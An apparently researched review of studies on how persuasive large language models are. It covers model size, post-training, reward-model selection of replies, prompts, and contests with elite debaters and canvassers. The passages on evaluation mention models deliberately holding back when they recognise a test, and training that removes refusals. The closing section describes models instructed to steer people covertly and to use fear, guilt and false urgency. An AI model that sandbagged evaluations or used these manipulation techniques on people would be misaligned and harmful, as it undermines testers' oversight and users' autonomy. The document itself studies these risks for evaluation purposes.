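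The published article limits its conclusion to single messages from models without special training in persuasion. According to the article, such training could raise its estimated ceiling of about 12 points. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), made a stronger claim, describing an "imminent ceiling" on the returns to model size. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, told the public that governments may need to worry less about model size and more about how people deploy the models.

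Results also differed by issue. Messages about affirmative action had small effects and larger models did little better, while messages about veterans' healthcare had larger effects that kept growing up to larger model sizes. The slope of 1.26 had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues. A tenfold increase in size would therefore add 4.9 points on an issue with a slope one standard deviation above the average, and 0.9 points on an issue with a slope one standard deviation below it. Familiar topics on which opinions have hardened may mask differences between models. Or every difference may be larger where people are easier to persuade, in which case the proportional gain from size would be the same on every issue.

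Pooling the early studies did not settle whether newer models persuade better. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between models and humans overall. Its preprint also reported no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. But the 95 percent interval for GPT-3 relative to GPT-4 ran from 0.25 standard deviations worse to 0.12 better. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.25 standard deviations is about 6 points, as much as the effect of a typical message. All the GPT-3 results also came from single messages and all the Claude 3 results from conversations, so comparing the two could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format.

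### Conversations, training and prompts

In a much larger experiment, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The team varied several features of the persuader and estimated the gain from each in percentage points.

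| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
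| Prompt to offer facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Post-training is what a developer does to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, such as teaching it to hold a conversation. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so post-training is the most likely source of the 3.5-point difference between them. That difference is slightly larger than the 3.2 points the team projected for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably much larger.

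The researchers tried two kinds of post-training themselves. Fine-tuning open models (models that anyone can download and retrain) on 9,000 especially persuasive conversations made no significant difference. The other method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the persuadee. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, an open model with only 8 billion parameters persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

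The gain from this method depends on how much the drafts differ, how many there are and how accurately the reward model predicts their persuasiveness. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 12 lies on average 1.63s above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 2.51s above it. Choosing with a reward model whose predictions correlate with actual persuasiveness at r gives about r times that gain. The gain therefore grows in proportion to r, but each extra draft adds less than the one before. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained so little partly because their drafts barely differed, which makes s small. They also think their result for open models is probably a minimum, because the reward model chose only among drafts written under the same prompt.

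The best of the eight prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out personal experiences and listening to them) did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Personalisation gave the model information such as the person's opening rating and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and party. It never added more than one point, which counts against the idea that a model with a person's profile could easily find the one argument that works on them. But a model could learn far more from years of someone's messages than from nine demographic and political facts.

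The changes that raised persuasion usually also raised the number of factual claims the model made. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects across all conditions. The researchers did not set the number of claims directly, so part of this relationship could be due to something else that changed with it. But a later contest with human experts supports the explanation that making more claims increases persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

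When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since an open model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result also conflicts with Anthropic's finding that permission to invent facts worked best. It remains unclear how much more persuasive a model would be if it lied freely and skilfully.

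The team also estimated the effect of combining all these methods. It identified the most persuasive conditions on one part of the data and measured their effect on another, so that a lucky result could not inflate the estimate. The effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, compared with 9.4 and 15.2 for the average condition. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate.

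### Whether the models, the people or the format had reached a limit

People who read a single message had clearly not moved as far as they could. In the *Science* study, participants from the same pool moved 6 or 7 points after reading a message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and 9 or 10.5 points after a conversation with the same model. Combining the levers raised the average to nearly 16 points. These participants were British adults discussing British issues, while the single-message study was American, but single messages had similar effects in both. The plateau in the single-message study is therefore weak evidence of how far people can be persuaded.

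*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reported that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* result deserves more weight because that study was much larger, and a smaller study can easily miss a difference of three points.

The short format explains only part of the plateau, though. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages, but model size didn't matter more in them. A tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points in conversation, or 1.8 among models with identical post-training, whereas a tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points to single messages. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because computing power also depends on the amount of training text, and because the single-message study included tiny models that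 could barely write. Still, they provide no evidence that bigger models have a large advantage that appears only in conversation.

The levelling off probably applies only to the gains from making models larger while changing nothing else. The single-message study kept post-training constant, used plain prompts and limited every message to about 200 words. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but it leaves out most of the changes that later raised the scores. A developer that improves its post-training every few months could see persuasion rise even if its models stayed the same size.

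It may still be impossible to move people's views much more than 16 points on such issues. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that human persuadability has hard psychological limits, but none of their conditions shows where such a limit would be. They also doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a study.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

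*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a federal minimum wage of $15 and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was the share of people who took the persuader's side, so the results can't be compared with results measured in points on a slider.

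In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for video. But a technical fault had replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers based the 5.9 on an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

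An earlier experiment by an overlapping team, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, and the researchers attribute the change to the new generation of models. But participants were exposed to more persuasion from the chatbots than from the video advertisement. A typical conversation had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the model, while the video lasted at most a minute. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model argues better than the people who made the advertisement, though it may be the right comparison for a campaign deciding how to spend its money.

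The second experiment, in November 2025, did not compare the models with human persuaders. Relative to a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 percent of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent. The order was the same on both issues, and Claude had also come first and Grok mostly last in August. General ability does not seem to explain this ranking. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four. Evaluators therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its results in other subjects.

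The August models' scores are not directly comparable with those of their November successors, because in November the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view. Grok 4 took part both times and offers a rough common reference. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and OpenAI's model went from 1 point behind to 3.8 ahead. The leads on immigration also grew. These changes are consistent with newer models being more persuasive, but most are small compared with the sampling error, and a single unusually low score for Grok in November would produce the same pattern.

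### Elicitation and the prompt that halved a score

In the *Science* study, the prompt to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of eight. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt alongside a plain instruction to persuade, and found that it made some models more persuasive and others less persuasive.

| Model (November 2025) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
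| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain prompt and last with the other prompt. The estimates have wide margins of error, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the larger August experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. An evaluator who used only the best prompt from the published research would have measured about half the effect that GPT-5 achieved with a simpler one. GPT-5's reported average of 15.6 also understates the effect it can have when someone tries both prompts and uses the better one.

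When a new prompt raises a model's score, the old score was only a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model has not changed. A higher score after further training is harder to interpret, because the training may have added an ability rather than revealed one. This distinction matters little to a safety evaluator if someone else could do the same training cheaply.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested this with an open model of 8 billion parameters and 835 participants, who read texts on ten political issues. Training the model on persuasive arguments raised its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous version. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. These results partly contradict the *Science* study, where training models to imitate successful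 conversations had not helped, so there is not yet a reliable way to make a given model as persuasive as possible.

In the same experiment, texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, although GPT-4-Turbo had clearly moved readers in the single-message study. With about 167 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The topics, the prompt or the presentation may also have made GPT-4's texts less persuasive.

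Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, including prompting, fine-tuning and extra computing power. It also says there will always be some way to raise the score further, so testers have no obvious stopping point. Such testing is unusually expensive for persuasion, because every new prompt needs hundreds of new participants. Anthropic tried having models judge the arguments instead, but the models' scores matched human reactions poorly.

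### Models that refuse or do not try

Many developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a model that refuses to persuade will score close to zero. If a model refuses in a share q of conversations and has an effect of e points in the rest, its average effect is (1 − q) × e. A model with an effect of 15 points that refuses 40 percent of the time would score 9, the same as a weaker model that never refuses. The low score would be a fair estimate of the risk from the model as released, but not of what it could do if somebody removed the refusals. Dalmiere and colleagues' starting model refused the persuasion task, but further training overcame the refusals. To put an upper limit on risk, Google DeepMind wants testers to use versions of a model that safeguards don't restrict.

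Open refusals are easy to count, and they were too rare to explain the low scores in these studies. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote every message requested in the single-message study. Chen and colleagues found one refusal in thousands of conversations, when a Claude model discussed both sides instead.

Half-hearted persuasion is much harder to spot. A model might argue clearly for the right side of the right topic, and so earn full marks for task completion, while leaving out the points most likely to change the reader's mind. It might do this because its developer trained it to be balanced. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, more hedging was associated with less persuasion, although the models may have hedged more with people who resisted. A model might also hold back deliberately because it recognised the test. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, warns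 that strong models could hide their abilities, and that outsiders who see only the output could find this extremely difficult to discover. Persuasion has no correct answer to check against, so a dull but competent argument contains no error that would show the model was holding back.

Training can undo some of this restraint by rewarding the model for persuading people, even if it would not otherwise have tried. But the reward has to be based on data about what has already persuaded people. The reward model in the *Science* study was trained on conversations of about nine minutes with GPT-4o, and it could select only among replies that the persuader drafted. If a much stronger model had an approach that never appeared in such conversations, this kind of training might not bring it out.

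A tester can therefore defend only a conditional limit, such as "no more than 16 points in a short conversation, for anyone who puts in as much effort as we did". The effort in the *Science* study was large by academic standards, but the operator of a popular chatbot could collect 56,283 conversations in a day and keep training on the results.

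## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

An effect of 16 points would be superhuman only if the most skilled human persuaders had a smaller effect on the same people. Most early contests, however, compared the AI with people who had no particular skill at persuasion.

### Lay debaters and paid crowd workers

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up 600 ten-minute debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, defending an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debated proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

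When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without such data. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without the data, its odds were only 22 percent higher, with a 95 percent interval from 16 percent lower to 77 percent higher, so it may have been no better than the humans. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, but they withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. GPT-4's lead over humans when it had the data still holds, but the study doesn't show how much of that lead came from the data.

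Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the humans wrote more than it did, so GPT-4 didn't win by producing more text. But its human opponents were ordinary participants, and about three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Participants who thought they faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing. GPT-4's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for this belief.

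*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The most persuasive people received £10 on top of their £5 fee. Of the 1,242 Americans recruited, some took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and a bonus for the most accurate. For each question, the quiz taker chatted for two or three minutes with a persuader, either Claude or another participant. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Claude got quiz takers to choose its answer more often than the humans did, whether that answer was right or wrong.

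A bonus motivates people to persuade, but it doesn't make them good at it. Exceptional skill would also be easier to detect in deceptive persuasion than in honest persuasion, because deception has more room to change quiz scores. If quiz takers would get 70 percent of the answers right on their own, arguing for right answers can raise their accuracy by at most 30 percentage points, while arguing for wrong answers can lower it by up to 70.

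Experts had taken part in one earlier contest, but they only wrote single messages. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate the language and beliefs of American political parties, and compared its messages with those of human persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 people. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), they reported that GPT-4 rivalled the experts and did better on some issues. The experiment didn't test whether skilled people would do better in conversation, where they can respond to what the other person says.

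### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance in their 2026 contest. Its four studies included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees, and the researchers published their plans for each study before collecting the data. In the first three, persuadees gave a 0-to-100 rating to a British policy, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age. They then chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, prompted to provide facts and evidence.

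The weakest human comparison group was 132 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys and experiments. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received another £10. They were comparable to the crowd workers in earlier contests.

A second group of Prolific workers had to qualify through a four-round tournament. Over three weeks, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with real persuadees, and the most persuasive advanced from each round. The 87 "selected laypeople" who entered the contest came from roughly the top tenth of tournament participants.

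The third group consisted of 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted for the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice, were paid £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and each held about five practice conversations.

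The fourth group consisted of 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and saw the policies a week in advance. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters could also earn £15 for each conversation if they were as persuasive as the AI, and proportionally less if they weren't. The debaters averaged about £8.50, or 57 percent of the full amount.

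Finally, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them read the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and chat with it. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then tried again on the same policies.

### How far ahead the AI was

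The AI beat every group. All figures in the table are percentage points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from a pooled analysis of the three studies, which compares each group with the AI's average across all three, about 12.9 points. The last lead comes from the coaching study alone. Within the uncoached debaters' own study, the AI led them by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 in the pooled analysis. The pooled figure uses more conversations, but the within-study figure is the fairer comparison, because participants were randomly assigned to an AI or a debater only within each study, and the studies ran at different times with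 different models.

The relevant comparison for the coaching is therefore between gaps of 6.0 and 4.1 points, a drop of 1.9. But the debaters improved by only about 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, so much of the narrowing apparently came from a lower AI score in the second study. After eight hours with a detailed record of their mistakes, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and contained more facts, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

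These leads look small on a 100-point scale. The hypothetical study of road charges assumed that persuadees' final answers typically vary by 15 points around the answer predicted from their opening rating. If that holds here, a lead of 4.6 to 6.0 points means that a randomly chosen persuadee of the AI moves further than a randomly chosen persuadee of an elite debater only about 60 percent of the time. Someone watching a handful of conversations would have trouble telling which persuader was better.

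The AI's leads were large compared with the differences between people. The elite debaters beat the random laypeople by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by more than that. The typical spread between individual human persuaders was only about 0.7 points, so the AI's lead over the debaters was roughly 7 to 9 times the spread. That multiple is uncertain because the spread is hard to estimate and seems to differ between groups. The researchers estimated a 0.09 percent chance that a new selected layperson would beat the AI. On a bell curve, that corresponds to a lead of about three times the spread (3.1 standard deviations), which would fit a spread of nearly 2 points in that group.

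The spread may be small because talent matters little when people discuss public policy, or because a short typed chat gives people little chance to use it. In the second case, the format would also limit an exceptional AI.

### Whether any one person matched the AI

In the first two studies, the AI's estimated effect was larger than that of every individual human persuader, not just the human average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, counting the returning debaters twice, for a total of 318 estimates. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 4.0 points below the AI's.

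This result is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first study. If persuadees' answers again vary by 15 points, a debater's own average has a standard error of 15/√18, or about 3.5 points, which is five times the spread between persuaders. The researchers therefore used a standard method that pulls each estimate towards the average of the person's group, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. The share of a person's distance from the average that survives is

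0.7² / (0.7² + 3.5²) = 0.04

A debater whose persuadees had moved by 15 points, more than the AI's did, would thus receive an estimate of about 8.6. The top score of 9.9 was barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7, as expected from so large an adjustment. The method is sensible for predicting how someone will do next time, but it would almost never identify a single exceptionally persuasive debater.

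When the researchers reran the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 persuaders beat the AI by enough to pass a 5 percent significance test. If all 318 had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed by luck, so human persuaders at the AI's level must have been rare, though the group may have included one or two. Someone twice as persuasive as the AI would probably have stood out.

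### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the first study, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply and averaged 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much speed and length mattered by making some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to about 51 words.

The models followed the instruction about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected them as the study went on. Each day they set a new target length:

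target = (E − p × M)/(1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already completed. If a model was supposed to average 51 words and had averaged 60 by the halfway point, its new target was (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 42 words.

At full speed, the AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but when held to their pace it tied with them, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, almost exactly as many as the unrestricted AI's, so shorter conversations were not the reason. Compared with the unrestricted AI, persuadees rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points in each case. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and they found it more human.

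The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims had larger effects, and the correlation was strong. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies that they made about 3 claims per conversation before it and 4.6 after. Yet they tied with the slowed AI, which made 12. The AI gained 4.2 points between 12 and 37 claims, or 3.7 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the number of claims. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points. The debaters evidently did something else that worked, such as choosing better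 facts or answering the persuadee's actual objection. The restriction also changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered most.

### Better arguments, or more of them

Whether the AI was superhuman depends on which conditions must be equal for both sides. When both had 14 minutes and the humans had to type, the AI was clearly more persuasive than the best group of humans. When both used the same number of words at the same pace, it did only about as well as elite debaters who had studied its methods.

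The first comparison is the relevant one for judging risk, because nobody who uses an AI to win votes or donations will make it wait 92 seconds before replying. A person who could type 300 well-informed words in a second would count as an extraordinary persuader, whatever the quality of each sentence. The second comparison matters more for predicting how far the AI's lead could grow, because people can only take in so much text.

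The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words in each of 6.5 exchanges, or about 1,900 words per conversation. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs about eight minutes to read that, more than half of the median conversation, and also has to write replies. Twice as much text would take 16 minutes to read, longer than the median conversation. Doubling the number of claims would also add only about 2.6 points, at the rate calculated above. A much stronger persuader therefore could not do much better in this format by writing more. It would need better arguments, a better understanding of the person or a longer conversation.

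Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* predicts that AI will become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. More knowledge may well help, but more speed would add little because replies already arrive faster than anyone can read them. The article also quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers the result "good news for human reasonableness" because it suggests that people respond to facts. That is a fair reading, and it makes the contest look more like a test of argument than of manipulation. However, it depends on the facts being true, and accuracy varied widely between the models.

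The contest therefore provides little evidence about persuaders who use other methods. Every AI in the three policy studies was instructed to inform. A model that built a person's trust or played on their fears might depend much less on volume, and neither the lead nor the tie would predict how well it did.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, for a median of ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

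Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations from the £1 bonus by 21.3 pence per persuadee and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was over three times as large. That ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead. An earlier version of the paper gave increases of 17.2 and 6.4 pence, with a 95 percent interval for the canvassers of 0 to 12.8 pence. At the bottom of that range the canvassers would have had no effect, and at the top they would have come close to the AI.

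The AI's advantage was larger here than on policy, where it was a little under twice as persuasive as canvassers from the same firm, even though fundraising was the canvassers' own trade and they knew this charity. Persuadees also rated the AI higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including the six it wasn't instructed to use. These ratings are hard to interpret, because someone who has just given money may think better of everything the persuader said. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI in this study, so it is unclear whether the donations also depended on how much the AI said.

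Typing to strangers for a share of a £1 bonus was unusual work for the canvassers, whose company had raised about £36 per donor over seven years. The bonus also puts a low limit on the measured outcome. A persuadee who would now happily give £50 and one who reluctantly gives the whole bonus both count as 100, so the measure can't distinguish a persuader who produces many of the first kind from one who produces many of the second.

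### How much further the scores could have gone

On policy, the AI's lead shrank as persuadees' starting agreement rose, from 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile to 3.7 points for people at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those who already agreed may have had less room to change. The size of the drop fits this explanation. If each persuader closes a fixed share of the distance between a person's starting rating and 100, the AI's lead is proportional to that distance, and people at the 25th percentile must have started about 2.4 times as far from 100 (8.7/3.7). Starting ratings of 20 and 66 would produce that ratio (80/34), and a gap of that size would be unremarkable for a divisive policy.

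Headroom may not be the only reason. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Supporters of a policy may already have heard the facts the AI offered.

People who opposed the policy at the start are the best test of how far a persuader could outscore the AI. After talking with the AI, 48 percent of them supported the policy, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. A perfect persuader would score 100 percent, only about 2.1 times the AI's result.

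The slider leaves more room, and at least among opponents, the end of the scale was not what limited the AI. Opponents presumably started below the midpoint of 50, so the 52 percent whom the AI didn't win over finished at 50 or lower, at least 50 points from the top. Even if all the others had moved to 100, the average opponent would still have had at least 0.52 × 50 = 26 points of headroom after the conversation, more than four times the AI's 6.0-point lead over the elite debaters.

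Across all persuadees, the largest effect the scale could record depends on the control group's final average. If that average were 40, a perfect persuader would have an effect of 60 points, or 4.7 times the AI's 12.9. If it were 60, the maximum effect would be 40 points, or 3.1 times the AI's. With about 1,000 conversations per group, the margins of error were around 1.5 points, so the same design could easily have detected a model twice as persuasive as the ones in the contest. A model ten times as persuasive would need an effect of 129 points, which is more than the scale can record.

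### Conditions the contest left out

The human persuaders might have done better in other circumstances. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign would let its staff prepare answers and paste them in, which could recover some of the lost speed. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a doctor.

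Speech could change the result too. People talk much faster than they type, and in a courtroom or a negotiation they can use their standing and their rapport with the listener. The researchers note that earlier studies give only limited support for this idea. Video was slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. The canvassers' results still suggest that skill depends on the setting. They had experience from thousands of conversations, but did about as well on policy as the best Prolific workers, who had practised the contest's format for three weeks. Competitive debaters are used to persuading judges who reward good arguments, which is not quite the same as persuading a private citizen. Successful negotiators, salespeople and swindlers did not take part, so "the best humans" here means the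 best people the researchers could recruit.

The AI may have had even more room to improve. The researchers used commercially available models without training them to persuade. On policy issues, they gave every model the kind of information prompt that had roughly halved GPT-5's effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If GPT-5.4, a later version used in the contest, reacted the same way, its score understated how persuasive it could be. The coached debaters, by contrast, had eight hours of help finding their best approach. An evaluator can conclude from the contest that AI led elite debaters by at least 4 to 6 points in this kind of chat, but better elicitation might widen that lead.

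Each conversation was also limited to ten exchanges, and persuadees could leave after two. When the researchers asked again months later, the effects on policy views had shrunk considerably and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Finally, persuadees could lose at most a £1 bonus by giving in to the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's persuasiveness may differ when people decide how to vote, whether to make large or regular donations, or whether to follow public health advice.

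## Experiments with real stakes, and what research ethics rule out

Participants in a persuasion test risk nothing by moving a slider from 42 to 53. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see this as a serious weakness of such tests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticise an earlier set of dangerous-capability tests in which some participants said whether they believed a claim, while others could at most donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity unprompted, so neither test is much evidence of whether an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The researchers who ran the tests had acknowledged this, but Narayanan and Kapoor complain that readers usually treat such results as evidence about safety anyway.

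They also believe that chance plays such a large part in some tasks that people already perform them about as well as possible. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

People can act against their own interest knowingly or unknowingly. A fraud victim usually thinks the investment is sound, so the fraudster only has to create a false belief. Someone who knowingly gives up their savings for a cause has to care more about the cause than about their own welfare, and it probably takes a much stronger persuader to make them care that much. In the quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human persuaders at simple deception, and people who accepted its wrong answers reduced their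 own chance of a bonus. But the human persuaders had no training and the possible loss was small, so the experiment doesn't refute the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. That allowance could determine whether the prediction counts as correct. In the contest with coached debaters, AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Someone who discounts AI's advantage in speed and stamina could call the prediction correct even if AI systems defrauded far more people than human swindlers do.

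*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay written by oliviahelens, disputes the idea that human performance is near a natural limit. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy before the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90. A version posted on a discussion forum calls the predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The protein example shows that a plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a limit. But "falsified" is too strong for persuasion, because the contests with trained humans measured opinions about policy and gifts to charity.

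### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most ambitious attempt to add stakes. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the US, the UK and India. Participants first answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with worse side effects.

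About a third of the participants then read a set of cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The cards favoured one side, and the researchers presented them as summaries of search results, analysts' opinions or reviews by a focus group. DeepMind's results therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading and understate the model's total effect.

The researchers gave the model one of two sets of hidden instructions. For some participants, they gave it a covert goal, such as steering people towards the risky fund, but told it not to deceive them or invent facts. For others, they explicitly told it to use manipulative tactics. They tracked eight of these tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own judgement.

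After giving their final answer, participants were asked for a commitment and for money. The commitment was to sign a petition in the policy experiments and to consult a professional adviser in the others. Participants in the policy experiments could also donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In finance, participants could stake an extra bonus on the strategy they had just chosen. In health, they could exchange part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

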